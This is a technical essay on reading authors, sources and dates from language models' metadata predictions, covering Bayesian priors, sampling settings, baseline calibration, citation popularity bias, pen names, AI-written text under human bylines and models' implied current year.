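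A more serious problem is that the method always picks a source from the candidate list, even if the true one isn't on it, because the posteriors add up to one. CTRL's ranking for the sentence about women voting may be an example, if the forums where people most often write such things had no code. Miralles-González and colleagues allowed the answer "none of these" when the best score fell below a threshold. They first subtracted the candidates' average from each score and divided by the standard deviation, because raw scores also depend on the text's length and topic. Their eight-billion-parameter model was then right 76% of the time on the fiction dataset, compared with 89% when the author was always on the list.

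Very small differences can produce extreme odds over a long text. Huang and colleagues found that most words in a text are about equally predictable under every author's model, and that a few words decide the result. In one blog post, "refuses" was strong evidence for the right author and "crappy" pointed to the runner-up. Adding up many small pieces of evidence is correct if the model's probabilities are accurate, but small errors add up as well. If an awkward header lowers the log probability of each token by 0.01 nats, the total over a thousand tokens falls by 10 nats, which makes the text about 22,000 times less probable.

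The odds therefore need checking against texts of known origin. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), which proposes a method for forensic comparison of texts, treats the summed log-likelihood ratio as an uncalibrated score and converts it into a measure of evidence strength using logistic regression on cases with known answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a simpler correction in a forecasting system, raising each likelihood to a power α below 1. In the example with sources A and B, an α of 0.5 would halve the 2.5 nats, reduce the odds for B from 12 to 1 to 3.5 to 1, and raise the posterior for A from 62% to 85%. The posterior depends heavily on α here, and the forecasting study chose its α on the same sample it used for evaluation.

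The header itself can also mislead. The essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* points out that a base model draws conclusions from the layout of a header and from which details are present or missing. "By Kelsey Piper" is a normal line above a news article, but "By gwern" would be odd there, and either would be unusual above a forum comment. A news article may therefore score higher under Piper's header because that header suits the genre. The researcher can measure this advantage by scoring several control texts under the same two headers, and then subtract it. This baseline correction works best when the control texts are of the same kind as the text in question.

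### When the two directions disagree

A coherent model would give the same posterior whether the source came before or after the text. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, write out the identity behind this for any two pieces of text. For a source and a text it is:

log p(x | c) − log p(x) = log p(c | x) − log p(c)

By Bayes' rule, a header naming source c raises the log probability of text x by as much as the text raises the log probability of c. Since p(c | x) can't exceed 1, this increase can't exceed −log p(c). A source with a prior of 1% can therefore raise the log probability of a text by at most 4.6 nats, however long the text is. If a header for such a source raises it by 30 nats, something is wrong with the prior or the model. A wrong header can lower the text's log probability without limit.

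With two candidates, comparing odds is easier. In the earlier example, A starts 3.0 nats ahead from its prior, and the text favors B by 2.5 nats, so a trailing field should put A ahead by 0.5 nats. If it puts A ahead by 2.0 instead, the two directions disagree by 1.5 nats.

Comparing two texts cancels the model's prior over authors. When the author field came after the text, the log odds of Gwern against Barnes differed by 10.57 nats between janus's two comments. A coherent model would give the same difference if we put each name first and scored both comments under it.

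Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran this kind of test on base models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. For the topic of novelists, they measured how much a phrase like "I prefer reading social observers" changed the odds of Jane Austen against William Shakespeare as the completion of "My favourite author is". They then put the author first and measured how much more probable the phrase was after one name than after the other. Over 6,460 comparisons per model, the correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the best models, and was generally higher for larger models. The two measurements agreed on the more likely candidate 64% to 76% of the time, compared with about half by chance.

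The trailing answers also moved too little. For each nat of evidence in the source-first scores, the trailing log odds changed by only 0.30 to 0.48 nats on average. At the rate for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the 2.5 nats in favor of B would change the trailing log odds by about 1.1 nats. Imran and colleagues don't know why the changes were so small. Noise in the source-first scores would flatten the relationship even if the model didn't update too little. The gap was wider for less probable phrases, so it may be wider still for whole documents, which are far less probable than any phrase in the test.

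It is less clear that scale helps. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) shows from the chain rule that, in theory, the probability of a text doesn't depend on the order in which one calculates it. Wagner and colleagues tested this by having models fill in two neighboring missing words in either order. Every model gave inconsistent probabilities, and among models that predict from left to right, the larger ones were worse. But those models had to fill in blanks by following instructions, which isn't what they were mainly trained to do. Imran and colleagues also argue that measuring the size of the errors, as some other studies do, penalizes models for confident predictions, while measuring a correlation doesn't.

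Chat models can show an even larger gap. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), the model's own writing was much more predictable to the model than human writing, but a text's predictability had little connection with the probability the model gave to having written it. Source-first scoring could have picked out texts that the model didn't identify as its own when asked.

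Wagner and colleagues note that a mismatch means at least one of the two estimates is miscalibrated, but doesn't show which. With metadata, a mismatch may not even show miscalibration, because the identity assumes that the source means the same thing in both positions. Newspapers print names above the text and letters print them below, so "By Beth Barnes" at the top and "- comment by Beth" at the bottom suggest different documents. A model with perfectly consistent probabilities could therefore still give different posteriors. A fair test needs a type of document where the name can appear in either place. *Taking LLMs Seriously* proposes training a model to make the two directions agree.

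If a candidate does better than the controls in both directions, a quirk of one template probably isn't the reason. But both scores come from the same model and can share a mistake. For example, if the training data contain many imitations of a famous writer under that writer's name, the model may attribute a new imitation to the writer in both directions.

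## Why common sources are named too often

When a field comes at the end of a text, the model's prior affects how it fills in that field, and its training data contains far more text from some sources than from others. If the model keeps naming one large forum or one famous author, this may be correct, because most texts of this kind in its training data came from that source. The model may also favor the common source more than the data justify. Or its probabilities may be accurate, but the sampling settings make the common source appear more often than those probabilities imply. A remedy for one of these causes can make the answers worse if the actual cause is another.

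### A correct prior and an exaggerated one

Suppose source A is 1,000 times as common as source B in the training data, and a text is 200 times as likely under B as under A. The odds that the text came from A are then 1,000 to 200, or 5 to 1. A model with accurate probabilities will fill in A with a probability of 83%, even though the text itself is strong evidence for B.

For texts drawn at random from the training data, 83% is the correct probability for A, because out of 600 texts like this one, 500 are by A and 100 by B. If the researcher samples one answer for each text at a temperature of 1, the model will name A about 500 times. It will get many individual texts wrong, but it won't name A too often overall. If the researcher instead records only the most probable answer, the result will be A all 600 times.

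The same 83% is wrong for a collection with a different mix. If the researcher took half the texts from each source, the odds for this text should be 200 to 1 in favor of B. Bayes' rule shows how to exchange one prior for another:

P_new(source | text) ∝ P(source | text) × new prior / old prior

Here the new prior is equal for A and B, so the formula divides A's odds of 5 to 1 by 1,000 and gives B a probability of 99.5%.

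An exaggerated prior produces much the same output. If the model treated A as 3,000 times as common as B, it would give A a probability of 94%. Giving too little weight to the text has a similar effect. Imran and colleagues found that trailing answers moved by less than half a nat for each nat of evidence. If the model gave this text half the weight it should, the odds for A would be 71 to 1, a probability of 98.6%.

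The problem also comes up in image classification. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) notes that a real class imbalance and a model bias both add a constant to each class's score, so the text alone can't separate them. Its method builds a candidate prior for each explanation and uses the images to choose between them. A metadata probe also needs outside evidence, such as documents whose sources the researcher already knows.

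### What the sampling settings do

A model computes a score x for every token and divides it by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. Keskar and colleagues write this as:

p_i = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

Sampling at temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. In the example, 5 to 1 becomes 25 to 1, and the probability of A rises from 83% to 96%. Over the 600 texts, A would appear about 577 times instead of 500. As the temperature falls toward zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, here A.

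Some settings remove unlikely answers. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 80%, B would disappear from the example, because A reaches 83% alone. After Beth Barnes's comment, " Beth" was only the fourth most probable token, so sampling with k = 3 could never have produced it.

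These settings make sense in other uses. When someone asks for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, and random sampling will sometimes choose one of those. Keskar and colleagues therefore recommend nearly greedy decoding, with a penalty on tokens the model has already generated so that it doesn't repeat itself. In a metadata probe, however, the less probable answers are part of the result, and nearly greedy decoding leaves most of them out. The penalty can also do harm if the software applies it to tokens in the prompt, because it then lowers the probability of any name that shares a token with the text.

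When a name spans several tokens, lowering the temperature favors common first names, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose three people called Maria each have a 20% probability of being the author, and one called Ingrid has 40%. Ingrid is the most probable author, but the first token "Maria" has a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding starts with "Maria" and ends with a person half as probable as Ingrid. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Maria" rises from 60% to 69%, though none of the three Marias is any more likely to be the author.

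### Large domains, common words and typical authors

It can be hard to tell when a prior is too strong. When Keskar and colleagues used CTRL to rank sources by control code, they rejected the training data's proportions as a prior because these favored large domains too much. But with accurate likelihoods, those proportions would have given the best possible guesses for texts drawn from the training data. The test texts were mostly single sentences, chosen to see which communities they resembled. If one domain is 1,000 times as large as another, a sentence of six or seven tokens must have a log-probability about one nat per token higher under the smaller domain for the two to be equally likely sources. An equal prior suits the question Keskar and colleagues were asking, but their finding doesn't show that the model itself exaggerated how common any source was.

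Classification tasks provide better measurements. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-3 on a dataset with equal numbers of texts on 14 topics. The model predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often the model predicted a label correlated with how common the label's name was on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67. In tests of factual knowledge, the model often answered with common names such as "America" when the right answer was rarer.

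These predictions are clearly wrong for a balanced test, but a prior learned from the web could produce them without exaggerating how often any name appears. They also depend on how common a word is, which can differ from how common a source is. "Adam" is a common first name, and "admin" is listed as the author of many pages written by different people. The model may therefore favor such a name in a metadata field even if no single person using it has written much.

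Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-3 tends to repeat answers from its prompt. When the prompt contained four solved factual questions, the 2.7-billion-parameter version gave one of those four answers 50% of the time, although one of them was correct only 25% of the time. It overused the last two answers more than the first two. If a researcher copies a forum thread into the prompt with the earlier usernames included, this tendency may partly explain why the model names one of those users.

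In 2023, janus reported several systematic errors in GPT-4-base's guesses about janus's texts. The model tended to place them on LessWrong, date them to 2020 or 2021, and assume a more typical author than the real one. The last error faded as janus wrote more.

Bayes' rule predicts this fading, because the prior stays the same while evidence from the text accumulates. In the film review example from Hu and colleagues, one candidate gained 6.1 nats on another over about 320 words. At that rate, about 360 words would cancel prior odds of 1,000 to 1. An exaggerated prior's influence would also fade, but later, so the fading doesn't show that GPT-4-base's prior was correct.

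Janus also remarked that LessWrong may be the right answer if the text is in the training data. An essay about language models might have started as a private note, a chat message or a forum post. Private notes rarely reach a training set, so if the essay is in one, it most likely came from a public forum. A base model predicts documents from its training data, so LessWrong can be the correct prediction even if janus wrote the text somewhere else. Anyone trying to find out where a new text came from has to allow for sources that the data collection missed.

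The dates may have a similar explanation. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so the model would treat a text from 2022 or 2023 as coming from the end of its data. Its prior for the true date would be close to zero, and ordinary stylistic evidence could hardly overcome that. This is a guess, and janus's report describes one writer's experience without giving probabilities.

### Famous papers in citation fields

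Citation fields allow a more exact test, because a researcher can compare the reference a model fills in with the one the human author chose and look up how often other papers cite each. An early test used Galactica, a family of language models for science that Meta released in 2022. Its developers took 1,869 citations from papers held out of training, gave the models the text before each one, and had them fill in the reference. They counted how often each predicted and each true reference appeared in the corpus, then compared the two distributions of counts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

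As the models grew from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, they became less prone to predict popular papers, and the share of correct references rose from 7% to 37%. The small models' stronger bias could happen even if their priors were accurate, because a small model gets less evidence from the surrounding sentences, so a paper's popularity has more influence on its answer. A model that gives only its most probable reference each time will also overuse popular papers, even if its probabilities are accurate.

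More recent models still have this bias. For *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues removed citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six chat models write replacements. They gave each model the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended. The works the models cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose.

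The gap was much smaller for citations that contrast a paper with earlier work. For two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was reversed, at 0.88 and 0.78 times the human figure. An estimate of the bias from one kind of citation may therefore be wrong for another. The human authors cited their own work or that of direct co-authors in 7% to 10% of cases, while no model cited such work in more than 1.6%. The models had the paper's title but no list of its authors, so they had little basis for predicting whose work those authors would know best.

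Liu and colleagues could include only references that they matched to a database. They matched between 40% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 82% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of each model's references, compared with 87% of the human references. Models probably garble references to obscure papers more often than references to famous ones. If so, the comparison left out some attempts to cite obscure papers, and the remaining references overstate how popular the papers the models tried to cite were.

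*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a gap that looks even larger. Across ten chat models, the median number of citations for references confirmed as real ranged from 359 to 1,132, while the medians for the fields as a whole were between 50 and 100. But the prompts asked for works that were "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", so famous works fit the request. Human authors don't cite at random from their field either. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the works they cited averaged 322 to 670 citations, depending on the purpose of the citation. Comparing the models' choices with human choices therefore measures the bias better than comparing them with the whole field.

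Naser also found that references a model gave in at least two of three runs were real 89% of the time, compared with 29% for those it gave only once. Keeping only repeated references would be an easy way to remove invented ones from a citation probe. But it would probably also remove obscure real papers, which a model is less likely to name twice, and so increase the bias towards famous ones.

Popularity may not be the only reason models name common sources too often. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, had eleven models choose up to ten papers from random panels of thirty. They hid the citation counts and venues, invented the authors and changed the years, but kept the real titles and abstracts. All the models still chose the same few papers far more often than random choice would. The models may favor certain content regardless of a paper's fame,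 or they may recognize famous papers from their titles.

The evidence on the age of cited papers is mixed. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which generated reference lists favored recent and highly cited work. Liu and colleagues found that models chose older papers than human authors did, especially for contrasting citations. All these later studies used models trained to follow instructions, so their results may include preferences from post-training that a base model wouldn't have.

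### Subtracting the baseline

A researcher who wants to know which source a text resembles, regardless of how common that source is, can measure the prior and remove it. Baseline correction uses the same subtraction as janus's information gain, but with a neutral text as the control. A field value's corrected score is its log probability after the text of interest minus its log probability after the neutral text. Holtzman and colleagues point out that ranking answers by such a score is the same as ranking them by how likely the text is under each one. For a coherent model, the corrected score therefore gives the same order as source-first scoring with equal priors.

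If A and B are the only candidates in the example, the model should give A 99.9% and B 0.1% after a neutral text. After the text of interest, it gives A 83.3% and B 16.7%. A's corrected score is −0.2 nats and B's is +5.1. The difference of 5.3 nats is the natural log of 200, the original factor in favor of B.

A model's estimate of the probability of v with no context is unreliable. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates "vary wildly", so they used the probability given only the end of the prompt as the baseline. In a metadata probe, the end of the prompt would be the template alone, such as "- comment by". With the largest GPT-3 model, their correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on ARC Easy, another set.

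Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, compares a fixed list of answers. The baseline is an input with no content, such as "N/A", and the correction divides each probability by what the same answer got there:

corrected P(v) ∝ P(v | text, template) / P(v | "N/A", template)

In matrix form, the correction multiplies the vector of probabilities by W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹, where p_cf holds the answers' probabilities after the content-free input. In one test of film reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. After the correction, a review counts as positive only if the model gives "Positive" a probability above 61.8%. In the test with "book" and "artist", the correction raised the largest model's accuracy from 22% to 60% when the prompt had no solved examples.

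However, "N/A" isn't always neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested it on a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the sentence appears to match the question, which biases the baseline towards "yes". Correcting with this baseline reduced a PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 81% to 57%. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) recommends using random words from the same kind of text, at a similar length, but that correction reached only 66% in Zhou and colleagues' test. In a metadata probe, "N/A" followed by "- comment by" may look like a deleted comment or an empty form, which has its own typical authors.

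Zhou and colleagues instead use the average of the model's answers over a batch of real texts:

baseline(v) = (1/M) × Σ P(v | text_i, template)

M is the number of texts. This method gave 82% on the same task, and around ten unlabelled texts were enough for a good estimate. Applying it to a metadata probe means running the same template on a range of ordinary documents of the same kind.

### When the correction favors rare sources too much

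Baseline correction removes a prior whether it is accurate or exaggerated, so the corrected score is not the probability that a source wrote the text. If the 600 texts come from the training mix, A wrote 500 of them, but baseline correction attributes all 600 to B. The corrected answer is then wrong for 500 texts, compared with 100 for the raw top answer.

A batch average can cause the same problem if most of the batch comes from one source. Suppose nine texts in ten are by A, the rest are by B, and the model's average probability for A is 90%. Dividing by the average multiplies the odds for B by nine. If the model gave a text an 80% probability of being by A, the division would turn that into a 69% probability of being by B, although nothing was wrong with the original answer.

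One compromise is to remove only part of the prior. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, divide by the baseline raised to a power α between 0 and 1. They use α = 0.75, which they chose on tests with known answers. In three other tests, the correction raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points. They warn that it lowers accuracy if the true mix of answers is extreme. Sources of text are often very unequal, so a metadata probe is a risky place to use their value unchanged. In the example with A and B, the result depends heavily on α:

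| α | Odds of A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 5 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 0.028 | 2.7% |
| 1 (full correction) | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The first row is right for texts from the training mix, and the last row is right for a collection with equal numbers of texts from A and B. If the model behaved as though A were 3,000 times as common as B when the true figure was 1,000, the researcher would need to remove only a factor of 3, or an α of about 0.14. Zhou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the strength of the correction. In their tests, this raised average accuracy by one point over the full correction but made results on a few tasks slightly worse.

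Very rare names cause a different problem, because the correction divides by a number close to zero. Suppose the probability of some username is one in a billion after a neutral text and one in a million after the text of interest. Its corrected score is 6.9 nats, higher than B's 5.1, even though the username is still very unlikely after the text of interest. The increase may come from a single word that the text and the username share. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) puts a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ under the baseline probability, but that is too low to affect this username. A floor of about one in a million would prevent the problem here, as would a rule that ignores any name with a very low probability after the text of interest.

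Baseline correction also can't make up for evidence that the model has underweighted. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that such corrections only shift the boundary between answers. If the model gives the text half the weight it should, the corrected odds for B are 14 to 1 instead of 200 to 1. B still comes first, but if the researcher then restores the true prior to get a probability, A returns to 98.6% instead of the correct 83%.

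## Why the field shows what is typical and not what the model has inferred

A model could have the right prior, give the text the right weight, and still fill in a name that isn't the writer's, because its task is to predict the words that follow "Author:" in the document. Those words, the printed value, may be a pen name, a job title or the name of somebody who never saw the text. A researcher usually wants the inferred value, meaning the author, date or source that the rest of the model's predictions point to. The two are normally the same for a signed newspaper article, but they differ for many other documents.

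An accurate model's answer combines two probabilities:

P(field shows v | text) = Σ_s P(s | text) × P(field shows v | s, text)

The sum runs over the possible true sources s. The first factor is the posterior for s, and the second is how often a text like this one would have v in the field if it came from s. A metadata probe measures the left-hand side, which equals the posterior only if the field always gives the true source.

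The simplest example of the difference is a placeholder, such as the "admin" that blog software often prints as a post's author. Suppose the text of a company blog post makes it 80% likely that Maria Lindqvist wrote it and 20% likely that a colleague did, and the blog prints "admin" on 70% of posts, whoever wrote them. An accurate model then gives "admin" 70%, Lindqvist 24% and the colleague 6%. The researcher can discard "admin" and rescale the other two to recover the 80% and 20%. But this works only because the blog hides both names equally often. If Lindqvist always posts as "admin" and the colleague always signs, the model gives "admin" 80% and the colleague 20%, and rescaling gives the colleague 100% instead of the correct 20%.

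### Pen names, ghostwriters and forgeries

The name printed on a pseudonymous text can be a correct answer without identifying the person who wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave chat models single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. For Reddit comments, they asked for the username. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of recent comments, and for 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year. For stories, they counted confirmed pen names as correct. A username links a comment to the account's other posts, but the model may have no information about who owns the account.

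Ghostwriting is harder to detect from the author field. Speechwriters write many of the articles published under politicians' names. Even if a model's predictions perfectly fit the habits of a senator's speechwriter, the model should fill in the senator's name, because such articles carry that name. The name is equally likely whether the senator or the speechwriter wrote the article, so the field can't show which of them did. Source-first scoring has the same limitation. A header with the senator's name raises the probability of whatever usually appears under that name, so if speechwriters wrote most of it, the header makes their style more likely.

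A fraudulent email may have a bank's name in the "From" line. A model that treats the message as fraud should still fill in the bank's name, since that is what appears there in such emails. The "Reply-To" line may be more revealing because the sender needs to receive replies at that address.

Imitations can also lead to the wrong name. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. The model had said it was familiar with 166 of these users and had also recognized their real comments. For 74 of those 166, it attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user. A name in an author field can therefore mean that the text resembles what usually appears under that name, even if someone else wrote it as a deliberate imitation.

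### Dates that belong to different layers

A newspaper can reprint an article from 2014 under a 2023 date. Web crawls collect pages long after people wrote them. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that the release dates of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, often don't match the dates of the text inside. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, adds that removing duplicates can hide which version of a page ends up in the training data. Prose from 2014 may therefore appear in the training data mostly beside a later date.

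Reposting only makes a printed date later. If a model recognizes the prose of 2014, it should assign some probability to later years and much less to earlier ones. So reposting can't explain why GPT-4-base dated janus's texts too early, to 2020 or 2021.

Catalogue dates have similar problems. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is a Polish corpus for training language models only on text from before 1918. It dates some documents by the period a digital library assigns to the work, and 90 documents with later text passed this check. Up to 0.38% of the corpus consists of translations and works by people who lived past 1918. Old text can also be mistaken for later text, because some of it contains dates that were still in the future when it was printed.

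In fiction, several dates can be correct at once. Take a page of a novel in the form of a letter that a character writes in 1890. Suppose the model's posterior is 70% for a new novel set in 1890, 10% for the first edition of a novel from 1890, and 20% for a modern reprint of such a novel. If we leave aside any effect of the field itself on the posterior, an accurate model would fill in three date fields like this:

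| Field | New novel (70%) | First edition from 1890 (10%) | Modern reprint (20%) | Probability of "1890" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dateline of the letter | 1890 | 1890 | 1890 | 100% |
| Copyright line of the edition | recent year | 1890 | recent year | 10% |
| "First published" | recent year | 1890 | 1890 | 30% |

The three answers describe the same assumed document. The dateline gives the time of the story, the copyright line gives the date of the edition, and "First published" gives the time of writing, so only "First published" shows whether the model assumes a new novel or an old one. A model that fills in 1890 in the dateline hasn't mistaken a new novel for an old one, and a recent year in the copyright line doesn't show that it has recognized modern prose.

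Scans of old books can also include text added by modern libraries. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes catalogue numbers, donors' notes and stamps such as "Harvard College Library". The developers tried to filter these out because their model was meant to know nothing after 1913. In an unfiltered corpus, a modern catalogue entry can follow a page of Victorian prose, so a model can be right to predict one there.

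### AI text under a human byline

A model could treat a text as almost certainly AI-written and still fill in a human name, because AI-written documents usually carry one. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI detector Pangram on about 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or entirely AI-generated. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

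Even if all seven had put the disclosure in the byline, 96.5% of these bylines would not have mentioned AI. A model that assigned 100% probability to AI authorship should therefore give an ordinary byline a probability of 96.5%. If it assigned 100% probability to human authorship, the figure would be close to 100%. The two log-probabilities differ by less than 0.04 nats, so an ordinary byline is almost no evidence of whether the model treats the text as AI-written.

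Few AI-written articles have an AI byline, but the probability of one is more useful. If one human-written article in 10,000 wrongly had an AI byline, the probability of an AI byline would be 0.01% after a text that is certainly human and 3.5% after one that is certainly AI, a factor of 350, or 5.9 nats. As with Beth Barnes's name, comparing a low probability with its value after a control text can reveal something that the top answer doesn't show.

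Such texts are now common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. So a human name in the author field doesn't rule out that a base model has begun to predict another AI's writing. But human bylines aren't always false. Over two-fifths of the articles that Russell and colleagues flagged mixed human and AI writing, so the named author may have written a good part of the text.

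The model may also fill in the wrong human's name. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 signed peer reviews from journals, of which Pangram flagged 770 as AI-generated. When they asked chat models to name the human author, the models named the listed reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the flagged reviews. Opus 5.5 was right for 28% of the unflagged reviews. AI prose gives little evidence about the person named as its author, so a base model would probably fill in a name that is common in that kind of document.

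Whether a person's name is a reasonable answer depends on how much the person contributed. Desai and colleagues distinguish the ideas of a text from its prose. Either can come from a person or a model, but an author field has no separate place for each contribution. In one test, Gemini 4 Argon rewrote human texts to hide the author's style but keep the content. Before the rewriting, Opus 5.5 named the right author for 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and afterwards it still did so for an average of 27.5. For these stories, the person's name is a reasonable answer even though an AI chose many of the words.

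Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't reliably give the inferred value. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was human because a date in it came before the spread of AI writing. When it argued this about texts with human ideas and AI prose, it judged the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 80% for such texts overall. But the date it cited may have made little difference to its verdict. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its judgments about the prose and at most four about the ideas, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

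### Does a base model have a year it doesn't state?

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured both the current year a model states and the year its other predictions imply. Their study is the clearest evidence that these two ways of reading a date can disagree, but it is weaker evidence that the model has inferred the right date and failed to print it.

The verb test indirectly finds the year at which a model's verbs after "In [year] there" switch from the past tense to the present or future. Over the 13 base models, it missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The method from *Dated Data*, which finds the month whose text the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. The shift from past to present also appeared with other sentences, including ones like "The mood was celebratory in 2019", where the verb comes before the year.

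The year the models stated was much less accurate than the year from the verb test. After the ten prompts that called for the current year, such as "Today, the year is", the OLMo 2 base models' answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, with only 4% to 6% on the top year. The verb test gave 2023 for the smaller final base model and 2024 for the larger one, close to the end of their data in December 2023.

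The models' verb tenses and the years they print could both be accurate predictions about the same data, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that the models had the right year and printed a typical one. For example, a training set might contain equal amounts of text from every year from 2004 to 2023, by writers who mention their own year three times as often as any one earlier year and never mention later ones. For every three present-tense sentences about 2015, there would be eight in the past tense, one from each later year. For 2021, there would be only two in the past tense for every three in the present, so the more likely tense switches to the present at 2021. After "The year is", the best prediction would be 5% for each of the twenty years, with an average of 2013.5.

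So a perfect predictor could give two answers more than seven years apart without having a hidden estimate of the current year. The verb test's result depends on how recent the newest data is, while the stated year depends on when a typical document was written. The real figures fit this explanation. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs after "In [year] there" in samples of the training data and found the same kind of switch, at 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second. The models' verbs switched at 2021 or 2022 after the first stage and at 2023 or 2024 after the second.

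The prompts are another reason for caution. Three of the ten were story prompts, such as "Write a story. Story: The year is". A story can take place in any year, so a wide spread of answers is reasonable. Two others were questions about which day of the week a holiday falls on "this year", followed by "For the year". That text could come from a web page listing many years. The reported averages combine these prompts with more direct ones. None of the ten included a document to be dated, so the study doesn't measure how well a base model would fill in a date field after a particular text.

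The results after fine-tuning fit the idea of a hidden year better. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested two OLMo 2 models fine-tuned on example conversations. Both output 2023 for every prompt, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%. They then fine-tuned the smaller base model on conversations without any number of 1,000 or more, which excluded years. It output 2021 for every prompt, but with a probability of only 19%. The conversations couldn't have taught it that year, so it must have learned it in earlier training.

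However, fine-tuning also changes the assumed document. A base model has to predict pages from any time, whereas a fine-tuned model predicts an assistant's reply, and most such replies in its data are probably recent. The prompts also differed. The fine-tuned models received questions and instructions that asked for the current year, but two of the base models' prompts, including the story example above, didn't mention it. Either change could move the answer from 2011 to 2021, even if the base model hadn't inferred the later year.

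Other experiments suggest that the model doesn't store a single current year that determines both its verb tense and the year it states. In the larger OLMo 2 base model, the choice of tense depended on one direction in the network's internal activity, located at the last token of the year, while the stated year had no such consistent location. Editing the weights of a fine-tuned model could change either the tense or the stated year and leave the other almost unchanged. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to the years in the fine-tuning data, the model stated 2223, but its verb tenses still implied that the present was 2022.

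The year the model gave and the year its verbs implied differed most clearly under prompting. The smaller model was fine-tuned on conversations that each began with a line giving the current year. When that line was changed to each year from 1900 to 2250, the model gave the new year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verbs matched the new year only 1.7% of the time and always placed the present between 2019 and 2030. Results varied among larger and newer models. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the new year, and its verbs matched it 53% of the time.

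Both the date field and the verb tenses can mislead someone using a metadata probe. If the prompt already contains a date, the model can repeat it without adjusting its other predictions, so a correct date field may only be a copy. The verb tenses in the study weren't a better guide to the conversation's date, because they mostly fit a date near the end of the training data. A base model might well continue several pages of prose from 1890 in the right tense, since they are stronger evidence of the date than one line stating a year, but the study didn't test this.

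### Reading the date from other predictions

To estimate a document's date from verb tense, a researcher could add openings such as "In 1885 there" and "In 1895 there" after it and compare the verbs the model produces with those it produces after control texts. But the tense depends on who is speaking in the text, and that may not be the author. In a new novel set in 1890, a character writing a letter would use the future tense for 1895, so the verbs would match the letter's date and give no sign that the author is modern.

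The knowledge a text presupposes is another clue to its date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measure how surprising short descriptions of historical events from different decades are to a model trained only on text from before 1931. The same approach could estimate the date a model assumes for a document. The researcher would add descriptions of events after the document and look for the year beyond which their log probabilities fall further than they do when the same descriptions follow a control text. The control is needed because famous events are more predictable than obscure ones, whatever the document's date.

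Base models do badly at simple versions of this test. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 base models to complete 54 sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". Only 4% of the answers were current at the end of the training data, while 81% were real but older. In a separate test, the models preferred the past tense for events that hadn't happened yet, such as the 2028 Olympics. An older answer isn't necessarily a failure, because a sentence about "the most recent" Olympics could come from a page of almost any year, and nothing in the prompt showed which. The prediction should be narrower after a full document.

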